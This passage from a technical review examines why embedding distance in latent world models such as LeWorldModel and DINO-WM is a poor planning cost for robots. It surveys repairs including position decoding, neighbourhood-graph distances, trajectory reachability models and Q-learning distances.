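The training program computes the second term by projecting the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and measuring how far the values along each direction depart from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Collapsed embeddings would all have the same value along any given direction, which the term penalizes heavily. The standard setting for λ is 0.1, but success on Push-T stayed above 80% for values between 0.01 and 0.2. The model has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, and reduces each image to 192 numbers.

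Maes and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on 10,000 simulated episodes for each of three tasks (two rooms joined by a door, Reacher, and a robot arm moving a cube) and on about 20,000 expert episodes of Push-T. On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%, averaged over three training runs and 50 tasks. The first two differ by only two tasks out of 50, so they are best treated as equal. LeWorldModel did better than both on Reacher, slightly worse than DINO-WM on the cube, and worse than both in the two rooms. Because its embedding is small, it plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, taking under a second per plan.

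You et al. retrained LeWorldModel with its published settings and tested it on 300 pairs of start and goal images per task, with goals 25 steps away. It succeeded in about 90% of trials on the two-room task, 100% on Reacher and 91% on Push-T.

LeWorldModel uses one vector per image and still matches the DINOv2 patches on Push-T, which weakens the explanation that a single vector loses too much spatial detail. A more likely explanation is that training on general photographs does little to preserve exact positions in a summary vector, whereas training to predict a moving block helps preserve them.

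Joint training also discards information that some tasks need. Maes and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to estimate physical quantities from the embeddings of the cube task. Probes on LeWorldModel's embeddings recovered the cube's position almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999 between the estimated and true values. The correlation was only 0.16 for the cube's rotation about the vertical axis and 0.21 for the gripper's. DINO-WM did much better on the gripper's rotation, at 0.92, but also did poorly on the cube's, at 0.30. A goal image can show the cube facing a particular way, but the cube's orientation will barely affect the distance.

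The PLDM paper, *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, focuses on navigation and poor training data. It concludes that planning with a learned model handles low-quality trajectories and new layouts better than methods that learn a policy directly. Those methods are still a good choice when good data are plentiful, and PLDM takes about 100 times as long to evaluate as they do.

### From internet video to a real arm

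The encoder in *V-JEPA 2* learned from far more data than any of these. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it trained on over a million hours of internet video by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of each clip. Models of this family usually prevent collapse by taking their training targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. After this pretraining, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the action-conditioned predictor on the 62 hours of robot video, so only the first stage was joint training.

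*V-JEPA 2* is the main evidence that embedding distance can guide a real arm in an unfamiliar laboratory. Terver and colleagues note that it moved objects more successfully than Octo, a model that outputs actions directly. But for picking up and placing an object, the planner received the three goal images described earlier, one after another. The distance only had to guide the arm through one short stage at a time, and a person had already chosen the stages.

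### Comparing encoders, distances and planners

The published success rates are hard to compare because the systems differ in many ways. Terver and colleagues started from DINO-WM and changed one component at a time. They tested on the maze, wall and Push-T tasks, two simulated reaching tasks from the Metaworld benchmark, and two tasks in a simulated kitchen called Robocasa. They also measured how closely planned movements matched the recorded ones in 16 videos of a real arm, without running the plans on a robot. A high score on these videos, labelled DROID after the training dataset, means that the planner chose movements like the operator's.

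DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 clearly beat V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 when the encoders were the same size. Terver and colleagues think this is because the DINO encoders separate objects more sharply, so a moving object changes only a few patches and the predictor can learn its motion more easily. DINOv3 beat DINOv2 only on the realistic images of Robocasa and DROID.

They also compared distance functions and search methods. The table shows the results for the best model they assembled. L2 is the Euclidean distance, and Nevergrad is a library of general-purpose optimisers.

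| Search and distance | Maze | Wall | Push-T | Metaworld reach | DROID score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, L2 | 83.9% | 78.8% | 70.2% | 58.2% | 48.2 |
| CEM, L1 | 79.7% | 46.7% | 63.4% | 55.1% | 47.2 |
| Nevergrad, L2 | 72.7% | 35.4% | 48.0% | 29.3% | 39.9 |
| Gradient descent, L2 | 17.7% | 1.1% | 9.1% | 55.3% | 0.0 |

Terver and colleagues conclude that L2 consistently outperforms L1. Their results mostly support this, but the advantage is large only on the wall task, and DINO-WM did slightly better with L1 on DROID (41.7 against 39.4). They also trained their predictors to minimise squared error, so part of the advantage may come from using the same measure in training and planning.

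The search method made a bigger difference. Gradient descent needs a cost that falls steadily on the way to the goal. On the Metaworld task, gradient descent did about as well as CEM, and with DINO-WM it did better (62.2% against 44.8%). On the wall task it almost always failed, either driving the agent into the wall or getting stuck at the edge of the image.

Some of the improvement came from adding a second distance to the cost:

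C = (distance between image embeddings) + 0.1 · (distance between embeddings of the robot's own position readings)

Without the second term, the Metaworld arm got close to the goal and then oscillated around it, because small movements near the goal hardly changed the image embedding. The second term makes the robot's final position an explicit part of the goal, so the user must supply that position as well as a picture.

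For simulated navigation, they recommend the small DINOv2 encoder, position readings, CEM and L2 distance, with the predictor also trained to predict two steps ahead from its own output. For real manipulation, they recommend a large DINOv3 encoder and a deeper predictor trained to predict six steps ahead in the same way, again with CEM and L2 distance. Larger models helped on the real videos but not in simulation. One possible reason is that states lie relatively closer together in a larger embedding. On a Metaworld task, the relative difference in distance to the goal was about ten times smaller with the large encoder than with the small one.

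The recommended models scored 78.8% on the wall task, compared with 64.1% for DINO-WM. Their lead was smaller in the maze (83.9% to 81.6%) and on Push-T (70.2% to 66.0%). On DROID they scored 48.2, compared with 39.4 for DINO-WM and 42.9 for the V-JEPA 2 planner. The V-JEPA 2 score is for a version that Terver and colleagues retrained after finding an error in the code for its training loss. The public version planned much worse, although its decoded predictions looked about as good.

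In Robocasa, the model succeeded only 25.4% of the time at reaching and 30.7% at placing, compared with 16.2% and 33.1% for the V-JEPA 2 planner. The benchmark's pick-and-place tasks were too long for these planners, so the researchers created shorter ones, including a placing task in which the robot starts with the object already lifted. The model rarely picked anything up because its estimates of the gripper's position were slightly off.

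The 66.0% for DINO-WM on Push-T is far below the 90% in its own paper. This is partly because Terver and colleagues executed each Push-T plan in full without replanning, but DINO-WM reached 86% in the original paper even without replanning. Differences this large between test procedures exceed most differences between methods, so only comparisons within one study are informative.

### What the training losses leave open

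None of these losses requires the distance to a goal to shrink as the robot makes progress. Reconstruction requires the embedding to determine the image, prediction requires the predictor's output to match the next embedding, and the terms that prevent collapse require the embeddings to spread out.

An encoder can satisfy all of these and still order states badly. Suppose a cup can stand at four places along a shelf, A, B, C and D, and each push moves it one place. The encoder assigns them these embeddings:

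A = (0, 0), B = (0, 3), C = (1, 3), D = (1, 0)

All four embeddings are different, so a decoder can tell them apart, and a predictor can learn every push exactly. If the goal is D, the squared distances from A, B and C are 1, 10 and 9. The first push toward D therefore raises the squared distance from 1 to 10. A planner that minimizes this distance still finds D, where it is zero, if it looks three pushes ahead, but one that looks only two ahead will leave the cup at A.

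The same argument works for any encoder E with a perfect predictor P. Take any reversible transformation h of the embeddings and define:

E′(o) = h(E(o)), P′(z, a) = h( P(h⁻¹(z), a) )

The new pair also predicts perfectly, so the prediction loss favors neither pair. But the new pair's distances can rank the states in a different order.

The extra terms only narrow the choice. PLDM's term for consecutive images keeps neighbouring states close, but it doesn't require states many steps apart to be far from each other. LeWorldModel's term controls the overall spread of the embeddings, and Jang and Ryoo (2026) argue in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* that this adds noise to the distance. The term requires the same variance in all 192 directions, even if only a few things in the scene can change. If two directions carried an object's position and the other 190 carried unrelated variation,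 position would account for only about 1% of the average squared distance between two random images.

Jang and Ryoo cite a more favourable theoretical result, a proof by Klindt and colleagues that similar training recovers the true state of an idealised world up to a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged. Real scenes may not meet the proof's assumptions. Even a perfect map of positions gives straight-line distances, which do not account for a wall between the robot and its goal.

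An embedding can also develop structure that helps planning without a loss that trains for it. Maes and colleagues found that the path of LeWorldModel's embeddings during Push-T episodes became straighter as training went on. Along a perfectly straight path, the distance to the endpoint falls at every step. In the two rooms, though, LeWorldModel's embedding encoded the agent's position as accurately as PLDM's but led to worse plans, so encoding the state accurately is not enough for good planning.

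The high success rates are partly due to how near the goals were. LeWorldModel's planner plans 25 simulator steps ahead, and Maes and colleagues chose goal images from 25 steps later in a recorded episode. At that range, some candidate plans can reach the goal, where the distance is close to zero even if the encoder orders the states along the way badly. When the goal lies beyond the planner's horizon, every candidate ends at an intermediate state, so the planner depends on the encoder to order those states correctly, which no part of the training required.

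## Why a smaller embedding distance can mean no progress

TwoRoom is a simulated task in which a point-sized agent must go through a doorway to reach another room. The planner receives an image of the agent at its destination, and the agent succeeds if it comes within 16 pixels of that spot. Nothing else in the scene moves, so each image depends only on the agent's position. This looks like the easiest of the four tasks used to test LeWorldModel, so the model's weak result is surprising. Maes and colleagues suggested that the regularizer might be responsible, because it pushes the embeddings toward a bell curve in 192 dimensions while the scene varies in only two.

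The failures become much more frequent as the goal gets farther away. In tests by You et al., success fell from about 90% for goals 25 recorded steps away to 66% at 50 steps and 27% at 75. In the failed runs they examined, the agent got stuck in one region.

Two teams diagnosed this failure in 2026. Both found that the embedding contains the agent's position but that the planning cost uses it poorly. One team attributes this to the weight that the distance gives to position, and the other to the shape of the embedding space. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* also distinguishes between what the embedding contains and how well the planning cost uses it.

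### Position is under one percent of the distance

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, tested LeWorldModel on 40 pairs of start and goal positions. Half of the goals were in the agent's own room and half were across the wall, at similar straight-line distances. With 50 actions, the planner succeeded in 2 of 120 runs (1.7%) across three trained copies of the model. The wall cannot fully explain the failures, because one copy they examined more closely reached only 1 of the 20 goals in the agent's own room.

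They then fitted a linear map from the embedding z to the agent's two coordinates:

position ≈ W z + b

On images left out of the fitting, this map was off by about 1.8 pixels and explained 99.8% of the variation in position (R² = 0.998). When the planner minimized the distance between decoded positions, with the model and search unchanged, success rose from 1.7% to 94.2%.

To see how much position contributes to the original cost, Li and colleagues split the distance in two. W has two rows of 192 weights, one row for each coordinate. If an embedding moves in a direction perpendicular to both rows, the decoded position stays the same. Let δ be the difference between the predicted embedding and the goal embedding. Then:

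P = Wᵀ (W Wᵀ)⁻¹ W

‖δ‖² = ‖P δ‖² + ‖(I − P) δ‖²

Here P δ is the part of the difference that affects the decoded position, and (I − P) δ is the rest. The position part made up 0.5% to 0.7% of the squared distance, less than the roughly 1% that two of the 192 directions would contribute if every direction contributed equally.

A small share does no harm by itself. If the rest were the same for every candidate plan, it would add a constant to every cost, and position alone would decide the ranking. The ranking goes wrong when the rest varies more between candidates than the position part does, as in this made-up example:

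| | Position part | Rest | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, which ends nearer the goal | 0.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Plan B, which ends farther away | 0.9 | 98.1 | 99.0 |

Plan A is better by 0.6 on position, but Plan B is better by 1.6 on everything else, so the planner chooses Plan B.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation by planning with each part separately. Success was 90.8% with the position part alone but stayed at 1.7% with the rest alone. When they fitted the linear map without any of the trajectories that supplied the starts and goals, the position part still achieved 89.2%. A larger search with the original cost function did not help on the one copy they tried, where 1,000 candidates and 20 rounds gave the same 2.5% success as 300 candidates and 10 rounds.

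The position part works surprisingly well given that it contains no information about the wall and half of the goals lie on the other side. The agent failed on 11 goals in total, so it reached at least 49 of the 60 across the wall. The planner looks 25 actions ahead, which is probably far enough for some candidates to get through the doorway and end up closer to the goal.

Jang and Ryoo found useful directions without knowing any positions. They fitted a linear rule to how embeddings change from one recorded step to the next and kept only the directions that this rule predicts with the least uncertainty. In a harder version of TwoRoom, with the planner looking twice as far ahead, this raised success from 60% to 96.7%. Keeping the same number of random directions did not give a comparable gain. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which embeddings vary most, also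 did worse on average across their tasks.

### A cost trained on elapsed time

Decoding the position requires someone to know it for thousands of images. The trajectory reachability model (TRM), which Li and colleagues propose as a repair, needs only recorded trajectories. It is a small network m that takes two embeddings from the same trajectory and estimates how many steps separate them:

m(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≈ | tᵢ − tⱼ |

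The network receives both embeddings, their difference and the absolute value of that difference. It trains on 100,000 pairs while the encoder and predictor stay frozen. The planner then uses m(predicted embedding, goal embedding) as its terminal cost and searches as before.

The main test used a different set of 100 start and goal pairs, with shortest routes of 120 to 205 pixels and half of the goals again across the wall. TRM had not trained on any trajectory that supplied a start or a goal. Averaged over three copies of LeWorldModel, planning with embedding distance succeeded in 7.0% of runs and planning with TRM in 96.7%. The earlier 1.7% for embedding distance came from the set of 40 pairs, on which TRM reached 97.5%, so the 7.0% is not an improvement.

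A network trained on shuffled time gaps never succeeded, so the improvement depends on the gaps and not on the extra network. With the correct gaps, the same method raised success for PLDM, the other jointly trained model, from 32.7% to 84.0%. The training pairs also have to include long gaps, since success on the 40-pair set was only 36.7% when no pair was more than 50 steps apart.

TRM also depends on which places appear in its training pairs. In one comparison, its success rate was 60% when many pairs included a position near the doorway and 7% when the pairs left that area out. A similar network, trained on true path lengths instead of elapsed time, reached 70% and 44% of goals after the researchers moved the doorway to two new places, and none after they rotated the wall.

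When goals are nearby, the embedding distance has few faults for a TRM to correct. Li and colleagues trained a TRM for each of seven other copies of LeWorldModel and set goals 25 steps away. Success rose slightly for four copies, did not change for two, and fell from 45 to 30 out of 50 for one taken from early in training.

The choice of objective also affects which plans the search considers, because CEM draws each round of candidates near those that scored best in the previous round. Li and colleagues ran the last round of 300 candidates in the simulator. The best candidate would have brought the agent 38 pixels closer to the goal than it started when embedding distance guided the search, and 128 pixels closer when TRM did. Even when they always used the simulator to pick the best candidate, the searches guided by embedding distance reached only 20.7% of the goals, because most of them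 no longer contained a good plan by the last round.

### False low-cost regions

You et al. placed the agent at 1,882 positions on a grid, encoded an image of each and computed its embedding distance to the goal. As expected, the embedding distance was low around the goal and rose steeply nearby. But it was also low in some places far from the goal, where the planner got stuck. In three failures that they illustrate, the agent stopped 83 to 109 pixels from the goal by the shortest route. Two of the stopping points were among the 5% of positions with the lowest embedding distance.

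A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For one of these goals, the rank correlation between the cost and the length of the shortest route was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over all positions. The agent succeeds once it is within 16 pixels of the goal, so the cost ordered positions well only where the task was already complete.

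In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) found the same pattern in a separate reproduction of LeWorldModel. The average embedding distance was 15.9 between positions less than 20 pixels apart and 20.0 between positions 60 to 80 pixels apart. The average levelled off at about 20.6, then fell to 19.9 for positions more than 150 pixels apart.

The regularizer explains the height of this plateau. With a variance of 1 in each of the 192 numbers, the squared distance between two unrelated embeddings averages 2 × 192 = 384, or a distance of about 19.6. Positions only 60 pixels apart are about as far apart in the embedding as two unrelated points. Small differences then determine which distant position has the smallest embedding distance to the goal.

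You et al. next checked whether the embeddings had lost the layout of the rooms by plotting the 192-number embeddings in two dimensions with five standard methods. PCA and a method that preserves straight-line distances folded the rooms over themselves, and distances in these plots had rank correlations of only 0.52 and 0.32 with real distances. The other three methods, which preserve each point's nearest neighbours, recovered the floor plan, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.92.

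They therefore propose that the embeddings lie near a curved two-dimensional surface, like a map printed on a crumpled sheet of paper. Two towns on neighbouring folds may be a centimetre apart through the air and 20 centimetres apart along the paper. Euclidean distance is the distance through the air, so it is accurate over short distances along the paper, where the sheet is nearly flat, but misleading over long ones.

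### Measuring along the surface

If this account is right, the planner should measure distance along the surface. You and colleagues estimate it with a neighbourhood-graph cost:

1. Encode 5,000 random training images. Each embedding vᵢ becomes a point in a graph.
2. Join two points if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The length of the link is their Euclidean distance.
3. Compute the shortest path Dᵢⱼ through the links between every pair of points.
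4. During planning, attach the predicted embedding q and the goal embedding g to their four nearest points in the graph.

The cost is then:

C(q, g) = minimum over i near q and j near g of [ ‖q − vᵢ‖ + Dᵢⱼ + ‖vⱼ − g‖ ]

If q and g are in each other's neighbourhood, the objective is ‖q − g‖. The graph uses no positions, actions or time labels. A CEM search takes at most 7% longer than it does with the ordinary distance.

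The table shows success on 300 pairs per setting. "Near" goals are 25 recorded steps away. "Far" goals are 75 steps away in TwoRoom, where every goal was across the wall, and 100 steps away in the other tasks.

| Task | Near, Euclidean | Near, graph | Far, Euclidean | Far, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 91% | 100% | 27% | 95% |
| Reacher | 100% | 99% | 81% | 100% |
| Cube | 48% | 58% | 35% | 51% |
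| Push-T | 91% | 91% | 13% | 28% |

The graph cost nearly solved the two tasks without contact. It also helped on the two manipulation tasks, but the planner still failed to reach most far Push-T goals and about half of the far cube goals. Quadrupling the number of candidates with Euclidean distance improved success on far goals by at most 3.2 points, so a larger search was no substitute for the graph cost.

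The graph cost might also produce these gains simply by stopping the planner from choosing implausible predictions, because it is high for any predicted embedding that lies far from all the training images. You et al. tested this by keeping the graph's points but replacing each shortest path Dᵢⱼ with the Euclidean distance between the same two points. Success on far TwoRoom goals fell from 95% to 41%, and on the cube and Push-T tasks this version did slightly worse than ordinary Euclidean distance. Most of the benefit therefore comes from measuring distance along the graph's links.

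They also replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, which executed every candidate and supplied the true final image for encoding. This test used 100 pairs per setting. The table gives the results for far goals.

| Task | Euclidean, learned predictor | Euclidean, perfect predictor | Graph, learned predictor | Graph, perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
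| Cube | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Push-T | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

The graph cost's advantage grew on all three tasks here. It would have disappeared if the graph cost had only been compensating for prediction errors, so this is the strongest evidence that Euclidean distance misranks even real outcomes.

Perfect prediction made the Euclidean planner slightly worse in TwoRoom at every goal distance. With near goals, success fell from 92% to 84%. Of the 16 tasks the planner failed with perfect prediction, it had solved 11 with the learned predictor. In all 11, the agent with perfect prediction stopped beside the doorway. From there, the true embedding distance rises along the straight line to the goal before it falls, so accurate predictions favour staying put. You and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned predictor sometimes made the embedding distance after moving forward look smaller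 than it was.

The graph's weakness is that one bad link can create a false shortcut. On far TwoRoom goals, success fell from 96% to 73% when You et al. halved the number of points, and to 45% when they used 60 neighbours instead of 15. All five versions with large drops had links that passed through the wall. In another graph, built for a retrained model, two such links appeared at the standard settings. The planner reached 16% of the goals whose shortest path used those links and 96% of the others. You et al. could spot the links by drawing the graph on the floor plan, but many real tasks have no floor plan.

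### Whether the two accounts compete

In TwoRoom, the two accounts seem to describe the same fault. A coil shows how this is possible. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor, and the encoder places its position on a coil that rises slowly as it winds around:

z = (0.2 u, cos 2πu, sin 2πu)

Here u is the agent's position, measured in turns of the coil. The first number gives the position exactly, so a linear map can read it perfectly. But the squared distance to the goal behaves like this:

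| Turns from the goal | Part from the first number | Rest | Squared distance | Distance along the coil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.01 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 12.6 |

An agent one full turn from the goal has a smaller embedding distance than an agent a tenth of a turn away, so it sits in a region where the distance is misleadingly small. On a coil of three turns, the first number also contributes only about 3% of the average squared distance. The planner can correct this either by using the first number alone, as Li and colleagues do, or by measuring distance along the coil, as You and colleagues do.

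TwoRoom probably works in a similar way. Its images have no changes in lighting or clutter and depend only on the agent's position, so the other 99% of the distance between two real images must also depend on position. The results of Li and colleagues support this reading. When they gave the trained TRM only the non-position part of each difference, it ranked candidates almost as well as with the whole difference (rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.59, compared with 0.54 to 0.62). That part was useless as a plain distance, but a nonlinear network could still extract the order from it. Jang and Ryoo call such directions noise, which describes their effect on the planner better than what they encode.

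In other tasks, the accounts can differ. If a scene contains moving shadows or irrelevant objects, much of the distance will be unrelated to the goal. A path along the surface would include those changes too, so the planner would need to give them less weight. Conversely, a linear map may not recover the state well when a joint turns in a full circle. Reacher has such a joint, and there the graph cost raised success on far goals from 81% to 100%, while the linear projection of Jang and Ryoo did no better than random directions. This comparison is only suggestive because the test settings were different.

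Reweighting also has to emphasize the right directions. Li and colleagues learned a separate weight for each of the 192 numbers, using true path lengths as training labels, but success on the 100-pair set reached only 21.3%. Position was probably encoded in combinations of many numbers, which separate weights cannot isolate.

The distance between decoded positions also doesn't account for the wall. But Singh found that planning with decoded positions raised the success rate from 26% to 88% on goals 100 steps away. A network trained to estimate the number of steps to the goal reached 98%. For positions equally far apart, its estimate was 24% higher when the wall lay between them.

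### Prediction errors that the search selects

Wrong weighting and wrong geometry both make the cost misrank real outcomes. But a planner can also fail when its cost ranks real outcomes correctly, because it only ever sees predicted ones. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the cost of an action sequence a as:

C(a) = C_real(a) + ε(a)

C_real is the cost the planner would compute from the real outcome, and ε is the effect of the prediction error. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest total, which tends to be one whose error lowers that total, even if the errors average out over all candidates. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

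Suppose one good plan has a real cost of 1, 299 bad plans have a real cost of 3, and the errors in the estimated costs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most negative error among the bad plans will typically be about −2.9, so one of them will appear to cost about 0.1. The planner will usually choose it over the good plan. When all N candidates have the same real cost, the chosen plan's estimated cost is too low by roughly σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. This bias grows with the number of candidates, so a larger search does not remove it.

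Jia and colleagues found this problem in the Metaworld arm tasks, using DINO-WM and a related model. A successful plan had a lower cost than a failed one 94% of the time when they computed the cost from real final images, but only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, when they used predicted images. In one task, the planner predicted that its plan would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

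The researchers addressed this by relying less on the model. They retrieved recorded demonstrations in which the arm started and ended in similar positions, and the robot executed the average of the 30 closest. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks. Using the model to choose among the retrieved demonstrations instead solved at most 87. Pham and Bera similarly argue that, with LeWorldModel, repeated optimisation concentrates on action sequences whose prediction errors happen to lower the predicted cost, so a low predicted cost is weak evidence of success.

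Prediction errors can also make a corrected planning objective less reliable. With the original LeWorldModel weights, Singh found that the step-estimating network's average error rose from 10 to 18 steps when it received predicted embeddings instead of real ones. Training it on predicted embeddings as well reduced this gap, but planning with it still reached only 34% of far goals, compared with 70% for planning with decoded positions. The linear map used to decode positions was cruder but worked better on embeddings unlike those in its training data.

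Some failures come from the search. Jia and colleagues found that in 29 of 34 failed Push-T runs with DINO-WM, a known solution had a lower predicted cost than every plan the search had tried. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) turned failures into successes by changing only how CEM samples actions. Standard CEM samples every small action separately, while their version samples one decision and holds it for a whole step of the model.

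A search failure in this sense can still be caused by the cost function. If the prediction is accurate, a plan that reaches the goal exactly has a cost near zero whatever the shape of the embedding space. The known solution would therefore have a lower cost than anything the search had tried, even if the cost function had steered the planner away from that solution and trapped it in a false low-cost region.

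### Pushing blocks and moving cubes

Both accounts explain much less about manipulation. Li and colleagues could not use elapsed time on Push-T, so they trained a network on the true positions of the block and pusher and the block's angle, all taken from the simulator. On a fixed set of candidates for goals 50 steps away, the network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the real remaining error, compared with 0.49 for embedding distance. But replacing embedding distance with these scores raised the success rate only from 40% to 42%, while adding the two raised it to 52.7%. For goals 75 steps away, the combination raised the success rate from 16% to 22%. Few candidates at that distance came close enough to the goal to count as successes, which limited how much even an ideal ranking could help.

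On the cube task, the elapsed-time version of TRM raised success from 6.7% to 11% at best. In a separate run, the two versions of the network reached 5.3% and 7.3%. On Reacher, both versions did better than embedding distance in the first experiment (about 94% against 89%) and clearly worse in the second (76% and 79% against 89%). So TRM's large gains in navigation are not yet a good guide to its performance on other tasks.

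Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separated prediction errors from faults in the cost by scoring the same 300 candidates twice, once from predicted outcomes and once from real ones. For LeWorldModel on Push-T, the rank correlation between the cost and the real remaining error was 0.19 with predicted outcomes and 0.63 with real ones. Prediction errors account for a large part of the misranking on Push-T, but the cost is still far from perfect without them.

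On the cube task, the correlation stayed near zero with both predicted and real outcomes, and embedding distance remained uninformative for all five types of model tested. The candidates came from the last round of a CEM search, so they were probably similar and hard to rank. Embedding distance may not help with this final choice between similar grasps, but it can still help over a whole cube task. You and colleagues reached 38% to 56% of the goals with it when prediction was perfect.

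Contact could explain why measuring distance along the surface is also not enough. Even with perfect predictions, planning with the graph cost reached only 74% of far cube goals and 36% of far Push-T goals. You et al. point out that a gripper can lift a cube it has closed around but not one a few millimetres away. Images of the two situations look almost identical, so the encoder may make them neighbours, and the graph then treats them as nearly equally close to the goal. The graph's links also have the same length in both directions, although an action involving contact can be much harder to undo than to do.

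## Learning a distance that reflects progress

Ideally, a planner would know how many actions each predicted outcome is from the goal. A network can learn to estimate this steps-to-goal distance from recordings of a robot, even without rewards or labels, because the recordings show which scenes followed which and how long that took. The trajectory reachability model is a recent example, but researchers had already run into the main difficulties by 2019.

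### Counting the frames between two images

The simplest method takes two images from one recording and trains a network to output the number of frames between them. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, minimised the squared error of this estimate:

loss = average over pairs with i ≤ j of ½ · ( d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i) )²

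Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the i-th and j-th images, and d is called a dynamical distance. It served as a reward for learning by trial and error, not as a planning objective. In eight hours, a robot hand learned from camera images to turn a valve by 180 degrees. A person showed it the goal by choosing a preferred image only ten times.

A network trained with squared error learns the average of its labels, so d reflects how long the recorded behaviour took rather than the shortest time possible. Suppose a block is 5 pushes from its target, and a randomly moving arm got it there in 5, 15 and 40 steps in three recordings. The network will learn a distance of 20. If another position is 8 pushes away but the recordings go straight from there to the target, the learned distance will be 8, and the planner will choose the position that is actually farther away.

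Hartikainen and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting new recordings as the robot improved, so that the behaviour became more direct. But their distance also ignores failures, because it is learned only from pairs of scenes where the robot got from one to the other. They give the example of a two-step route that sometimes ends in a dead end and a three-step route that always works. The learned distance along the risky route is 2, however rarely it succeeds. They therefore trained the robot to minimise the sum of the distances over all the states it visits, so a long stay in a dead end adds a lot to the total.

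### Finding the quickest route in wandering data

A planner that has to work from a fixed set of recordings cannot wait for the behaviour to improve. Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, had only recordings of random movement for their simulated tasks. Their method, MBOLD, replaces regression with Q-learning, a standard technique from reinforcement learning. Q(s, a, g) is the reward the robot can still expect if it takes action a in scene s and then heads for goal g as efficiently as possible. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and every step of delay multiplies that reward by a discount γ below 1. If action a leads from s to s′, then:

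Q(s, a, g) = 1 if s′ = g, and otherwise γ · (maximum over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g))

When the quickest route needs d more steps after the action, this gives:

Q = γᵈ, so d = log Q / log γ

With γ = 0.9, an action that reaches the goal immediately has a Q of 1, and an action that leaves the goal one step away has a Q of 0.9. An action that leaves the goal five steps away has a Q of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so a Q of 0.59 corresponds to a distance of five steps.

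The maximum in Q-learning removes much of the effect of wandering, because it keeps the quickest known continuation instead of the average one. Q-learning can also join recordings. If one recording goes from A to B and drifts away, and another passes through B and reaches the goal three steps later, regression has no training pair that links A to the goal. Q-learning takes the value of B from the second recording and passes it back to A through the first.

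Two random camera frames almost never match exactly, so the reward would almost never appear. Tian and colleagues therefore use an image from a few steps later in the same recording as the goal. A network trained only on such goals has no examples of goals that the robot failed to reach, and it underestimates how far away those are. It also needs training pairs whose two images are far apart.

Random pairs are a poor choice for this because the arm is usually in a different place in the two images, so the network can predict a large distance from the arm alone. MBOLD instead searches 200,000 recorded images for one in which the arm's joint angles are nearly the same. The objects in the two images are probably in different positions, but a network that compared only the arms would predict a very small distance, and training corrects that error. Half of the training goals are later images from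 the same recording and half are arm-matched images. MBOLD uses the joint angles only to find the pairs, and the finished distance function takes only images as input.

To choose actions, the planner predicts 13 steps of video for each of 200 candidate action sequences and scores the last frame with the learned distance. The researchers trained the distance on 10,000 random episodes and tested the planner on a simulated arm that had to push an object to within 5 cm of its goal position. The arm succeeded in 55.2% of trials with the planner, but in only 19.2% when it chose each action directly by its Q value, with no predictive model. With two extra objects on the table, the success rates fell to 44.8% and 15.6%.

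Tian and colleagues suspect that, with such rare rewards, the network learns little from fixed recordings about which of two actions is better. One action changes the remaining distance by about one step, so a small error in the estimate can make the worse of two actions look better. Sequences of thirteen actions can lead to outcomes much further apart. Planning with shorter predictions did worse in their tests, which fits this explanation.

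Another experiment changed the cost function but kept the same predictor and search. Planning with the Q-learning distance succeeded more often on every pushing task than planning with frame-gap regression or the embedding distance of a variational autoencoder, although regression was competitive on some of them.

The clearest result comes from an experiment with a real drawer. The researchers trained both networks on 1,000 existing recordings of a real robot arm, gave the robot a goal image and ran ten trials per task. They judged success only by the drawer's position.

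| Task | MBOLD | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Close the drawer | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With ten trials, the difference in opening could be due to luck, but the difference in closing is too large to explain that way. Pixel error again rewards matching the arm's pose, which the robot can do without closing the drawer.

The improvement made the arm's own position less precise. When the real arm only had to reach a given place, it stopped 14 cm away on average with the learned distance and 6.6 cm away with pixel error. In simulated tasks that also involved moving an object, the arm ended within 5 cm of its goal position in 64.4% of trials with the arm-matched pairs and 83.4% without them, although the object ended up in the right place less often without them. Training on these pairs makes the network give the arm less weight, which suits a task like closing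 a drawer but is a problem when the next step requires the gripper to be in an exact pose.

### Replacing the cost and keeping the models

Several methods from 2026 leave the encoder and predictor alone and learn only a new cost. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, rely on the order of the frames and not on their exact spacing. They take an image from a recording, a near image k steps later and a far image Δ steps after that. A small network f maps each embedding to a new one, and the distance is d(x, y) = α · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖, where α is a learned scale. The training loss is:

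loss = max( 0, m + d(start, near) − d(start, far) )

The loss is zero once the far image is farther from the start than the near one by at least the margin m. This avoids predicting an exact number of steps, but the order of the frames can also be misleading. If the arm moves away and comes back, the far image may look almost like the start, but the loss still pushes the two apart.

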